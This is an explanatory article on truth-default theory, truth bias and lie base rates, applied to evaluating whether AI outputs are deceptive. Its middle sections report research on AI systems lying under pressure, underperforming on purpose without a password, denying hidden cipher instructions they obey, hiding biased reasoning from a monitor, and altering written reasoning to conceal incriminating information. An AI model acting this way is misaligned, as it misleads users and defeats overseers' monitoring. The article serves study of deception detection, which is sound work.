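# Truth-default theory, truth bias and lie base rates in judging AI outputs

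## What counts as a lie, and how judges are scored

Research on deception detection measures how well a judge can tell honest messages from deceptive ones. In most studies, both the judge and the sender are people. People and other AI models now also judge whether AI systems' answers are honest.

An evaluator might check 1,000 answers from an AI system, ten of them deceptive. If she marks every answer honest, she is right 990 times but catches no deception. If she is more suspicious and wrongly flags one honest answer in twenty, she raises about fifty false alarms and catches at most ten deceptive answers. A smaller sample may contain no deceptive answers, so finding none tells her little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

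An important difference between her situation and most experiments on human lie detection is that the experimenters make half of the messages lies. People also mostly assume that what others tell them is honest. This is the basis of truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in 2014. To ask how far his findings apply to AI outputs, we first need a definition of "lie" that fits both people and AI.

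### Deception, lies and honest mistakes

*Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) defines deception as misleading another person intentionally, knowingly or on purpose. A lie is a kind of deception in which someone says something they know is false without signaling to the listener that it is false. A person can therefore deceive without lying, for instance by deliberately leaving out an important fact. A novelist does not lie, because readers know that the story is fiction. Levine counts communication as honest if it has no deceptive purpose, intent or awareness, even if it is inaccurate or incomplete. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts sun, for example, has made an honest error.

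A false statement is therefore not necessarily a lie, because what the speaker believes also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* illustrates this with a problem for the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. Suppose A tells B there is no board meeting on Thursday. A believes this, but thinks there is a meeting on Wednesday and hopes B will conclude that there is none all week. If there is a Thursday meeting after all, A lied by the dictionary's definition, despite believing the statement. Levine's definitions more sensibly imply that A deceived B but did not lie.

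The distinction between lies and errors matters even more with AI systems, because language models make many false statements through ignorance. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated two properties that earlier tests often conflated: accuracy, which is how well a model's beliefs match the facts, and honesty, which is how well its statements match its beliefs. A model that repeats a false belief is inaccurate but honest. They pointed out that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, so a model that knows more will look more honest.

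A deceptive AI output can therefore be defined as one that misleads its reader while the system has, by some stated test, information to the contrary. This definition covers misleading omissions as well as lies, but not honest mistakes. It leaves out Levine's requirement of intent, which researchers have not found a reliable way to check in an AI system.

### Why intent is hard to establish

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of the difficulty. They study strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label an output as strategic deception, an observer has to know something about the system's beliefs and goals.

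Observers usually know either what a person or animal wants or what it believes, and they infer the other. If a dog wants food and walks to the cupboard, it presumably believes there is food inside. For a language model, both are uncertain. A model that only converses also gives observers little evidence besides its words. A man who swears that a safe is empty and comes back at night to open it shows that he didn't believe what he said. But if a chatbot asserts one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, neither statement is obviously the one it believes.

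Even behaviour that clearly misleads may involve no plan. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot do otherwise. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player who bluffs is the only one of the three to deceive strategically, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to think and would play differently against a different opponent.

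AI examples are harder to place on this scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned, in an earlier experiment, to summarise loan applications for a second model that decided on them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The first model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but a researcher couldn't tell from the summaries alone. They would have to vary the situation, especially what the model has reason to think its reader believes, and see whether the behaviour changes.

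Role-play also makes it harder to decide whether a false statement is a lie. In one MASK scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether security has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and, as in a short story, described its own posture and steady gaze between lines of dialogue. An actor who speaks false lines deceives nobody, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the scene as real. When they told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. They also asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to occur in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing, although the researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

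A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least all the evidence an outsider could use to infer its beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying so under questioning, and they found the claim very difficult to dislodge. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is part of why they interpret the first case as a changed belief rather than obedience to an instruction. If that interpretation is right, Gemini was not lying when it falsely said it was Qwen, because it believed it was.

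### The tests in use

Researchers have responded by replacing intent with something they can observe. The most common method compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no incentive to lie. MASK consists of 1,500 scenarios in which a prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in a given year. Ren and colleagues then ask the model about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Evasive replies are not counted as lies, nor are replies in cases where the model's neutral answers were inconsistent. The automated procedure matched the team's hand labels on 86.4%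 of 150 examples.

This test does not check intent. Ren and colleagues tried to build intent into the scenarios by choosing situations, such as press statements and grant proposals, where the output could plausibly mislead a real audience. They also left out prompts that offer the model new evidence, to avoid changing its beliefs, though the Qwen case suggests that a prompt can change a model's beliefs without new evidence. The test does not cover omissions, so a model that hides the important fact passes if it says nothing false.

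In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead count any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not it is meant to mislead. By this definition, a model lies if it is asked to name the capital of France incorrectly and answers "Toronto". They use this definition because these are the falsehoods that someone with access to the model, but no other source of truth, could in principle detect.

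von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compare each statement with the model's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sample five such answers per question and drop the questions that the assistant gets wrong. When the same model plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round, they label the denial a lie. They accept that it is not a clear example of deception, and justify the label on safety grounds, since the reader meets the same false content whatever produced it. Smith and colleagues would hesitate over that label. The share of lies in a set of AI outputs thus depends partly on whose test produced the labels.

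Comparison with a neutral answer works less well when it is unclear which condition is neutral. Wang and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems well if the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise. They counted a problem as a case of lying if the model solved it at least 75% of the time with the password and its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points without it. But the model's ordinary state is without the password, so it may have believed its wrong answers. To check, they had the model write the user's next message after each solution. The model went on to concede an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of right ones, so this is only moderate evidence that it knew its wrong answers were wrong.

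A model's actions can be better evidence of what it knows. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple letter-shifting cipher and to deny knowing of any such instructions. The model carries out the hidden instruction, so it must in some sense have read it, and its denial contradicts information it has just used. This kind of proof works only when the system acts on the information it conceals. It also doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive, because the researchers directly trained it to make the denial.

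The last test in common use compares a model's answer with the chain of thought that many models write out beforehand. If the reasoning states a plan to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues consider the label generally unambiguous. But a judge using this test will label any deception that the model does not spell out "honest", and written reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer. Developers do not show the reasoning of some models at all, which is why Ren and colleagues did not rely on it.

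This evidence may be losing value. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September the news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately alter its written reasoning to hide incriminating information. It quoted OpenAI as saying that such control makes the reasoning less trustworthy evidence of a model's alignment.

### The standard experiment and its scores

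Psychologists who study human lie detection can label statements more easily because they arrange the lies themselves. In the standard experiment, people called senders make honest and deceptive statements, and the experimenter knows which are which. Judges watch, hear or read each statement and must then choose between "honest" and "lie". Half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of an earlier survey of the field, calls this even split ubiquitous.

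In a forced choice, a judge who has no idea must still pick an answer, and her guess is counted as a belief. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, argue that leaving no room for indecision compromises the evidence that people lean towards believing what they hear.

Every verdict falls into one of four cells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge assesses 100 messages, of which 50 are honest and 50 are lies:

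| | Judge answers "honest" | Judge answers "lie" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest message | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Lie | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The judge has made two kinds of mistake: 15 false accusations and 30 missed lies. The usual scores all come from this table.

- Truth accuracy (T) is the share of honest messages that the judge calls honest: 35 of 50, or 70%.
- Lie accuracy (L) is the share of lies that the judge calls lies: 20 of 50, or 40%.
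- Total accuracy (A) is the share of all messages that the judge gets right: 35 plus 20 out of 100, or 55%.
- The base rate of lies (b) is the share of the messages that are lies: 50%. The experimenter sets it, and it determines how much T and L each count towards A.
- Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. Its measure is the share of all messages that the judge calls honest: 65%.

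A judge who called more than half of these messages lies would show the opposite tendency, lie bias.

Total accuracy hides differences in discrimination, which is a judge's ability to tell lies from truths, apart from any leaning towards one answer. A second judge might also answer "honest" 65 times, but be right about 45 of the honest messages and 30 of the lies. Her truth bias would be the same 65%, but her total accuracy would be 75% because she discriminates better. Someone who answered "honest" every time would have no discrimination, however many answers were right.

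The leaning depends on the threshold, which is how much evidence of deception a judge needs before answering "lie". If the judge in the table became more reluctant to accuse, some of the 35 "lie" verdicts in both rows would change to "honest". T might rise from 70% to 84% while L fell from 40% to 24%. Total accuracy would only fall from 55% to 54%, and the judge would be no better at spotting lies.

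A high share of "honest" verdicts is a sign of truth bias only when it exceeds the share of messages that are honest. If five of 100 messages are lies, a flawless judge answers "honest" 95 times. Evaluators of AI outputs seldom know what share of the messages is honest.

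## The presumption of honesty and what suspends it

In the standard experiment, the experimenter asks a judge to decide whether each message is honest. Levine argues that in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for such a verdict, people usually believe a message without wondering whether the speaker is lying. He calls this state the truth-default. His theory describes how people leave it and why they are usually right to be in it.

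### From message to verdict

Suppose a man tells a colleague that he missed a meeting because his train was late. In Levine's theory, her response can go through five steps:

1. She understands the message and believes it. She does not decide that he is honest, because the question has not occurred to her.
2. Something makes her consider deception. Levine calls this a trigger. Perhaps she took the same line that morning and her own train was on time.
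3. If the trigger is strong enough to cross a threshold, she becomes suspicious and leaves the truth-default. A weak trigger may have no effect, though several weak ones can add up.
4. She looks for evidence. She might try to remember what he said last week, ask him which train he took, or check the timetable.
5. If she finds enough evidence of deception, she concludes that he lied. Otherwise she may go back to believing him, or stay suspicious without reaching a verdict.

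The threshold in step 3 is separate from the one that determines how readily a judge answers "lie". A person can become suspicious easily and still want a lot of evidence before accusing anyone. Most people never reach the second threshold because nothing makes them suspicious enough to cross the first.

Years may pass between the first step and the last. Levine reports on his research page, *Deception and Deception Detection*, that people outside the laboratory mostly discover lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence, and rarely catch one on the spot by watching the speaker.

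### What can act as a trigger

In *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, a dissertation written under Levine, Clare (2014) lists five triggers that the theory names. The examples here are invented:

- **A motive to lie.** A salesman who earns commission praises a used car.
- **A dishonest manner.** A guest hesitates and looks away while explaining how the vase broke.
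- **Incoherent content.** A traveller's story puts him in two cities on the same evening.
- **A conflict with known facts.** An applicant claims to have managed a shop that the interviewer knows had closed by then.
- **A warning from someone else.** A neighbour phones to say that the man reading meters in the street is a fraud.

A trigger only has to make someone wonder about deception, and it need not be good evidence of it. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, explains that manner is a particularly poor guide to honesty because some people lie smoothly and some honest people are so awkward that almost everyone doubts them.

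The idea that a suspected motive can suspend the presumption of honesty has some experimental support from outside Levine's group. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings and Veracity Judgments* describes an experiment on three statements about sexual harassment. (CBCA is a method of assessing testimony by its content.) Most participants given no further information judged all three statements truthful. Information suggesting a motive to lie made participants less likely to believe a statement, unless the statement was of high quality. A motive can therefore lead people to look harder at what someone says, though they may still believe it.

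The effect of a warning about deception depends on who gives it. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors and how politicians reactivate voters' truth-default* reports a study of 209 voters who saw a political news interview involving an accusation of deception. Their belief in the accusation depended on whether they suspected the journalists of having a motive to deceive.

### Passive and active belief

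The colleague in the first example might believe the story about the train passively, because she never thought of doubting it, or actively, because she doubted it, looked up the timetable and found that the train really was late. If someone asked her afterwards whether the man was honest, she would say yes in both cases.

The share of messages judged honest does not show whether judges believed by default or after considering deception. People can leave the truth-default and still be truth-biased. In Levine's first deception experiment, published in 1990, he and Steven McCornack warned some judges that they might hear lies. The warning reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it. These judges had already considered deception, so their remaining belief was active.

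Experiments that ask participants "truth or lie?" cannot measure passive belief, because the question is itself a trigger. In *When to believe lies*, Levine demonstrates this by pointing out to his readers that most of them would not have wondered whether he really wrote his book *Duped* until he raised the question. They have now wondered about it, though few will seriously doubt that he wrote it.

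Most of what researchers know about human lie detection, including the average accuracy of 54%, therefore describes people who have been asked to look for lies. An evaluator who checks an AI system's answers for deception is also looking for lies, but someone who asks a chatbot a question in order to use the answer is not. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) starts with students who used references that an AI model had made up. Made-up references may be mistakes rather than deception, but a student who never thinks to check will accept either.

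### What people think about when nobody asks

Researchers who study passive belief have to find out what listeners are thinking without mentioning honesty to them. They usually use thought-listing, in which participants write down whatever went through their minds and coders count the thoughts about honesty or deception.

Clare describes an experiment of this kind that he and Levine ran with 72 participants, who watched taped interviews in which people talked about their own lives. Each interview had 16 messages, each made up of one question and its answer. Participants listed their thoughts as they went, some before answering the standard question about whether each message was honest and others afterwards. Those who had not yet seen the honesty question mentioned honesty or deception for 4.23% of messages, compared with 23.93% for those who had already answered it.

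In a follow-up, 68 participants each interviewed someone working for the experimenter face to face and reported their thoughts aloud. Mentions of honesty fell to less than 1% of messages without the prior question, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and to 8.46% with it. Some participants may have been unwilling to voice doubts they would have written down, so the lower figures do not necessarily mean that people were more trusting in person.

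In his dissertation, Clare tested whether people think about honesty more when they have something at stake. He showed 186 undergraduates a video of a ten-minute job interview with another student. Half believed she was applying to be a research assistant, which would hardly affect them, and the rest believed she wanted a seat on a student advisory board, which might affect them. He also told a third of the participants to try to tell whether she was lying. After the video, everyone listed their thoughts and filled in a questionnaire on how much they had considered her honesty. Some listed their thoughts first, and others started with the questionnaire.

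Participants listed about seven relevant thoughts each. The average number that mentioned honesty or deception was small in every group:

| | Listed thoughts first | Filled in questionnaire first |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Instruction to look for lies | 0.79 | 1.54 |

Participants mentioned honesty almost as often when the post would not affect them (0.72 times on average) as when it might (0.81 times). This was a weak test of the stakes, because even the group with more at stake rated the interview's relevance to them at only about 4 out of 7.

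More surprisingly, participants who had just heard that the applicant might be deceptive, and that they should try to catch her, still averaged less than one thought about honesty if they listed their thoughts first. Across the whole experiment, 41% of participants never mentioned honesty, and about as many commented on the applicant's low-cut blouse as on whether she was telling the truth. Clare thought this should alarm researchers, who rely on such instructions in nearly every study and had not checked whether they work. It should also worry anyone who assumes that human reviewers will keep deception in mind because their guidelines mention it.

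Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore (2020) tested a wider range of material. Each participant watched one of six video clips, including educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an absurd parody of a news report. Participants then listed their thoughts, and a program searched the lists for words related to deception. There was little sign of disbelief except among people who watched the parody, and even some of them expressed none.

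### Is unprompted lie detection close to zero?

Levine concludes that when researchers do not prompt people to think about deception, it often does not come to mind, and their accuracy at detecting lies in real time "approaches zero". He cites the video-clip study in support, but his favourite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as an ordinary participant. Researchers who use confederates know that real participants almost never suspect the confederate. If participants could spot lies 54% of the time in daily life, this method would not work.

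The thought-listing studies support the first part of his claim well. The coders counted any mention of honesty, including remarks that someone seemed sincere, so suspicion must have been rarer than the percentages suggest. If people have to think of deception to detect a lie, and if they listed all their thoughts, detection can't be more common than these mentions.

However, the lists may be incomplete, since Clare accepts that people may write down only the thoughts that are most prominent and easiest to put into words. The results from his questionnaire were very different. Without being told to look for lies, participants scored 5.26 out of 7 for having considered the applicant's honesty. The two measures correlated at only 0.33. *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?* reports a similar conflict. Most voters who watched an interview with a presidential candidate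 did not mention deception when they listed their thoughts, but they reported distrust and suspicion on rating scales.

The scales may have prompted people to think about honesty, or the lists may have missed doubts they already had. Clare's table supports the first explanation, because participants mentioned honesty more often after filling in the questionnaire. But it does not rule out the second, and both could be true.

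A low rate per message can also add up over a long conversation, which gives a person many chances to become suspicious of a liar. Participants in the first experiment mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the 16 messages in an interview, or about 0.7 messages on average.

The evidence for near-zero accuracy is weaker than the evidence that deception seldom comes to mind. Counting people's thoughts about honesty does not measure how many lies they catch. The video-clip study did not test lie detection in the sense used here either, because a parody does not try to deceive anyone who recognises it as a parody. The example of confederates is persuasive, but it is a general observation about experiments designed to avoid suspicion. Near-zero accuracy is plausible for a convincing lie with nothing to give it away, but less plausible for a lie that contradicts something the listener knows, which is one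 of Levine's own triggers.

People may also be less trusting online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But people who rate information for truth are already thinking about whether to believe it, so such results do not show that someone scrolling through the same material would doubt it.

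### Why believing usually pays

On his page about the theory, Levine says he considers truth bias useful and likely to lead people to correct conclusions, even though it tends to make them overlook lies. He says he once saw it as lazy or flawed thinking.

He argues that communication would hardly function if people had to check everything before acting on it. A new employee who doubted every instruction, name and room number would never start work. He also argues that most of what people say is honest, so someone who believes it all will usually be right. Being fooled occasionally therefore does less harm than constant checking would.

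The second part depends on how often people lie. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) followed 632 participants for 91 days, during which the participants told 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. Lies made up 7% of their communication, and almost 90% of them were little white lies.

The average does not describe a typical person. About three-quarters of participants consistently told few lies, and a small number of prolific liars told most of them. For example, if nine people in a group of ten tell no lies today and the tenth tells twenty, the average is two each. *Does information about the frequency of lying impact perceptions of honesty?* calls the figure of two lies a day "highly misleading" because most people tell none on any given day.

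Earlier surveys by Serota and Levine found the same skew in the United States. Levine (2025), in *What's New with Tim*, lists a later paper that reports long-tailed distributions of lying in seven studies from five continents. The pattern appears to be robust, but the exact rates are less certain because these studies rely on people's reports of their own lies, and heavy liars may report theirs inaccurately. Rates also differ between groups, with teenagers lying often according to *Teenagers Lie a Lot*, a 2013 paper by Levine and colleagues.

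If 7% of messages are lies, a listener who believes everything is right 93% of the time. She will do much worse with prolific liars, but she will meet few of them. Levine says that trust is advantageous where honesty predominates and being fooled also does little harm, while suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious".

The diary study suggests that everyday lying meets both conditions, since lies are rare and mostly trivial. An AI system's lies might be rare but serious. Suppose it deceived its users only once in 10,000 answers, but that lie was about whether it had disabled a safety check. Users would nearly always be right to believe the system, but doing so could still be a serious mistake.

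The rarity of lies also does not show that people believe passively. Street, a psychologist, argues in his adaptive lie detector account that people make informed judgements from whatever evidence they have. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, summarise this as people without useful cues making an "educated guess" that a message is honest because most messages are. Levine and Street can therefore accept the same figures on lying but disagree about how listeners come to believe what they hear.

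### Does understanding a claim mean accepting it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert offers a more basic explanation of belief. He sides with Spinoza, who thought that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it. Rejecting the claim is a separate, later step that takes effort, and if something interrupts that step, they go on believing what they heard. On the usual view, which Gilbert associates with Descartes, a person first understands a claim and then decides whether to accept it.

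Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990). Participants read statements about the meanings of invented foreign words and learned after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials, they had to respond to a tone while taking this in. The interruption later led them to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. If people stored each claim neutrally until they judged it, the interruption should have caused both errors.

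Levine credits Gilbert as one of his sources and also writes that doubt requires mental effort, but their claims are different. Gilbert's is about what happens in the moment of understanding any statement, whoever makes it and why. Even someone who strongly suspects a lie would have to accept it briefly to understand it. Levine's claim is about the belief that a speaker is honest, which can last for years if nothing disturbs it. He could be right even if people understand statements without first accepting them.

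Gilbert's account remains disputed. Street and Richardson object that forced choices count an undecided person's guess as a belief. Their objection is relevant here because an interrupted participant may be unsure, and a tendency to guess "true" when unsure would produce some of the same errors as automatic acceptance.

### Reluctance to accuse

People may also answer "honest" without believing it, because a false accusation hurts the person accused and can embarrass the accuser.

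von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, measured how often people make accusations when money is involved. They first paid people to write true and false statements about their plans for the weekend. Each of 510 judges then read one statement and decided whether it was true, with a bonus of £0.50 for a correct answer. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies. They also knew that an accusation would cost the writer part of their pay.

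Only 19.22% of judges accused the writer of lying. Overall, judges were right 46.47% of the time, not significantly different from chance, and 40.82% of the accusations were correct. In another group of 510, judges could ask for a computer's prediction but never received one. They made accusations in 23.14% of cases, not significantly more than the first group.

The low rate is striking because the judges had no financial reason for it. When half of the statements are lies and a judge cannot tell which, "true" and "false" are equally likely to win the bonus. Answering "true" also spared the writer a loss. This is what one would expect if people prefer not to harm others by accusing them wrongly.

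But judges who simply believed most of the statements would also make few accusations, and von Schenk and colleagues interpret the result partly as support for truth-default theory. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because accusations cost the writer money in every condition. A group whose accusations had no effect on the writer would have helped. If that group's accusation rate had risen close to 50%, most of the reluctance to accuse would have been social.

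The experiment also provides little evidence about passive belief, because every judge had to consider whether the statement was a lie. Reluctance to accuse comes at the last step of Levine's sequence, after suspicion. The thought-listing studies reduce this problem, because participants could write down a doubt without costing anyone money.

A reader who flags a chatbot's answer as deceptive does not take money from a person or call anyone a liar to their face. If reluctance to do these things explains much of people's apparent trust, they should be more willing to accuse an AI system. But if they trust mainly because deception does not occur to them, removing that reluctance will make little difference.

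### Can the theory be tested?

Truth-default theory holds that people believe what they are told until something triggers doubt. Critics can object that the theory is hard to refute unless it specifies the triggers in advance. Levine names five, but Clare suggests several more, including dislike of the speaker and the listener's occupation. If the list is open-ended, a defender can always look for a trigger after someone becomes suspicious. If someone stays trusting despite an obvious motive to lie, the defender can say the trigger was too weak to cross the threshold.

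Clare's own experiment shows how this might happen. He expected people with more at stake to think more about honesty, and they did not. One explanation he considered was that a job interview already gives the applicant a motive to lie, so all the participants were suspicious from the start. But he acknowledged that most of them had written little or nothing about honesty in their thought lists, so the explanation works only if the lists missed their suspicions. He concluded that researchers still did not know what makes people consider honesty, apart from direct instructions and questions about it.

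Levine maintains that researchers have tested all of the theory's major claims and replicated the results. He has a good case for predictions that name a particular trigger. An experimenter can give one group information about a motive, withhold it from another and compare their judgements, as in the harassment study. Levine also points to a test of the motive trigger in Korean art-forgery scandals. If motives had made no difference in these studies, that would have been evidence against that part of the theory. The broader claim, that nobody becomes suspicious without *some* trigger, is much harder to falsify this way.

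Successful predictions about triggers do not necessarily favour Levine over his rivals. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare their theories and find that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Street holds that people treat a motive or a contradiction as evidence, and weigh it in the same way whether they end up believing or disbelieving the speaker. Levine holds that people need a trigger to reach a "lie" verdict but not to believe. An experiment that asks for a verdict will often give the result that both theories predict. Studies of unprompted thought are more likely to distinguish the theories, because Levine's depends on the claim that most listeners are not weighing the speaker's honesty at all.

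## Why truths are judged better than lies

Judges in the standard experiment recognise most honest messages but miss about half of the lies. Levine calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who had it as a master's student at the University of Hawaii.

Levine, Park and Steven McCornack documented the effect in three studies published in 1999. Judges were much better than chance at recognising honest messages but often significantly worse than chance at recognising lies. Total accuracy, which earlier researchers had consistently put just above 50%, hid this difference. Levine, Park and McCornack suggested that the honesty of a message may be the best single predictor of whether a judge will be right.

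They also questioned whether total accuracy measures a single ability. In a good arithmetic test, pupils who do well on the odd-numbered questions also tend to do well on the even-numbered ones. If judges who are good at recognising truths tend to be bad at recognising lies, the average of their two scores does not measure either skill.

### How truth bias creates the gap

Suppose a judge cannot tell lies from truths and answers "honest" at random to 57 of every 100 messages. She will correctly judge 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies. The 14-point gap comes entirely from her bias toward answering "honest".

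A judge who can discriminate will have the same gap if she leans equally far, provided that half of the messages are lies. Let B be her truth bias, the share of all messages that she calls honest. She calls a share T of the truths honest, and a share 1 − L of the lies. With equal numbers of each,

B = (T + 1 − L) / 2, and so T − L = 2B − 1.

Truth accuracy therefore exceeds lie accuracy whenever she answers "honest" more than half the time. Since total accuracy A is the average of T and L, her two scores also follow from A and B:

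T = A + B − ½ and L = A − B + ½.

In an experiment with equal numbers of truths and lies, the veracity effect follows mathematically from truth bias. Experiments had to establish that people are truth-biased and measure how strong the bias is.

### The evidence from 206 documents

The largest body of evidence comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents dated from 1941 to 2005, about a third of them unpublished. In total, 24,483 judges in 384 separate samples assessed 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each from a different stranger and just under a minute long. The meta-analysis excluded studies in which judges had training, knew the sender or used aids such as a polygraph.

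Judges who had to choose between "honest" and "lie" were right 54% of the time on average. The best sample reached 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven samples exceeded 60%. The extreme results mostly came from small studies, so Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance.

For 207 samples, they could calculate accuracy on truths and lies separately. Judges correctly classified 61.34% of honest messages and 47.55% of lies, and they called 56.86% of all messages honest. The formula above predicts a gap of 13.7 percentage points from that truth bias, and the actual gap was 13.8. (The formula need not fit perfectly, because a minority of studies did not use an even split.)

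Samples that judged lies more accurately tended to judge truths less accurately (a correlation of −0.53), as Levine and his colleagues' criticism of total accuracy would suggest. Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in how suspicious their judges are, and much less in how well those judges tell lies from truths. After allowing for sampling error, they estimated that the standard deviation between studies was about 8 percentage points for the share of "honest" verdicts and 4.5 for total accuracy.

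The same pattern appears when their averages are broken down by the type of study:

| | Judged honest | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 52.18% | 50.52% |
| Sound only | 58.78% | 53.01% |
| Video with sound | 56.32% | 54.03% |
| Sender had no special motive to be believed | 57.24% | 53.36% |
| Sender had such a motive | 53.43% | 53.85% |
| Judges without relevant expertise | 55.69% | 53.31% |
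| Expert judges | 52.28% | 54.51% |
| Sender was talking to someone other than the judge | 55.51% | 54.06% |
| Sender was talking to the judge | 65.32% | 52.27% |

The experts included police officers, psychiatrists and auditors. They were more sceptical than other judges but hardly more accurate, and their small advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts also did no better than non-experts when both judged the same messages.

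People who were talking to the sender themselves were the most trusting. By the formulas above, their averages imply that they recognised roughly 68% of truths and only 37% of lies. These comparisons are across studies that may differ in other ways. But experiments that directly compared the two roles also found that people were more inclined to believe someone they were talking to, and found no significant difference in how well they told truths from lies.

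Only silent video reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. People who read a transcript did better, and not significantly worse than people who could hear the speaker. They were also less inclined to believe the speaker than people who watched video with sound were. Reading a transcript is the closest of these conditions to reading a chatbot's answer.

Bond and DePaulo started from total accuracy and treated the difference between truths and lies as one result among many. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* reanalyses their data using truth-default theory and focuses on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the even split between truths and lies. This change of emphasis is reasonable because, if people correctly judge 61% of truths and 48% of lies, an average of 54% applies only when there are about as many lies as truths, as there were in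 343 of the 384 samples.

### Separating discrimination from threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a judge's ability to tell truths from lies and her leaning towards one answer. It assumes that each message gives the judge an impression of how honest it is, and that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, one for truths and one for lies. If the judge has any ability, the curve for truths is centred slightly higher. She answers "honest" whenever her impression is above some cutoff.

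The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures discrimination. The distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the centres is c, which measures the judge's leaning. Here a positive c means the cutoff is below the midpoint, so the judge leans towards "honest".

Both can be calculated from T and L. A function called z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, and z(84%) is about 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. Then

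d′ = z(T) + z(L) and c = [z(T) − z(L)] / 2.

For the rounded averages of 61% and 47%, z(T) is 0.28 and z(L) is −0.08, so d′ is about 0.20 and c is about 0.18. The unrounded averages give a d′ of 0.23. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each sample separately and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22.

These are very small values. If d′ is 0.20, the curves overlap so much that a randomly chosen truth will seem more honest than a randomly chosen lie only about 56% of the time. The following table shows what would happen if judges with this ability moved their cutoff:

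| Leaning | c | T | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 1.00 | 86% | 18% | 52% |
| As in the meta-analysis | 0.18 | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| None | 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Equally suspicious | −0.18 | 47% | 61% | 54% |

If judges leaned toward neither "truth" nor "lie", the veracity effect would vanish, but they would still be right only 54% of the time. Truth bias therefore explains why people judge truths more accurately than lies, but they do badly overall when half of the messages are lies because they can barely tell the two apart.

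Bond and DePaulo also report a d of about 0.40, which is easy to confuse with d′. Both measures divide a difference between truths and lies by a standard deviation, but d usually uses the standard deviation of scores across judges. Judges called 61.3% of truths and 52.5% of lies honest, a difference of 8.9 points before rounding. That difference equals 0.40 standard deviations if the standard deviation of judges' percentages is about 22 points.

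This spread depends partly on how many messages each judge sees. If judges assess eight truths each, luck alone will make their percentages vary with a standard deviation of about 17 points. With 32 truths, this falls to about 9 points. A longer experiment can thus produce a larger d even if its judges are no better at detecting lies.

Bond and DePaulo point out that a d of 0.40 is larger than 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. An effect of this size is good evidence that people do better than chance, but it does not mean that someone relying on a single verdict will do much better than with a coin toss.

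### Why lies are so hard to tell from truths

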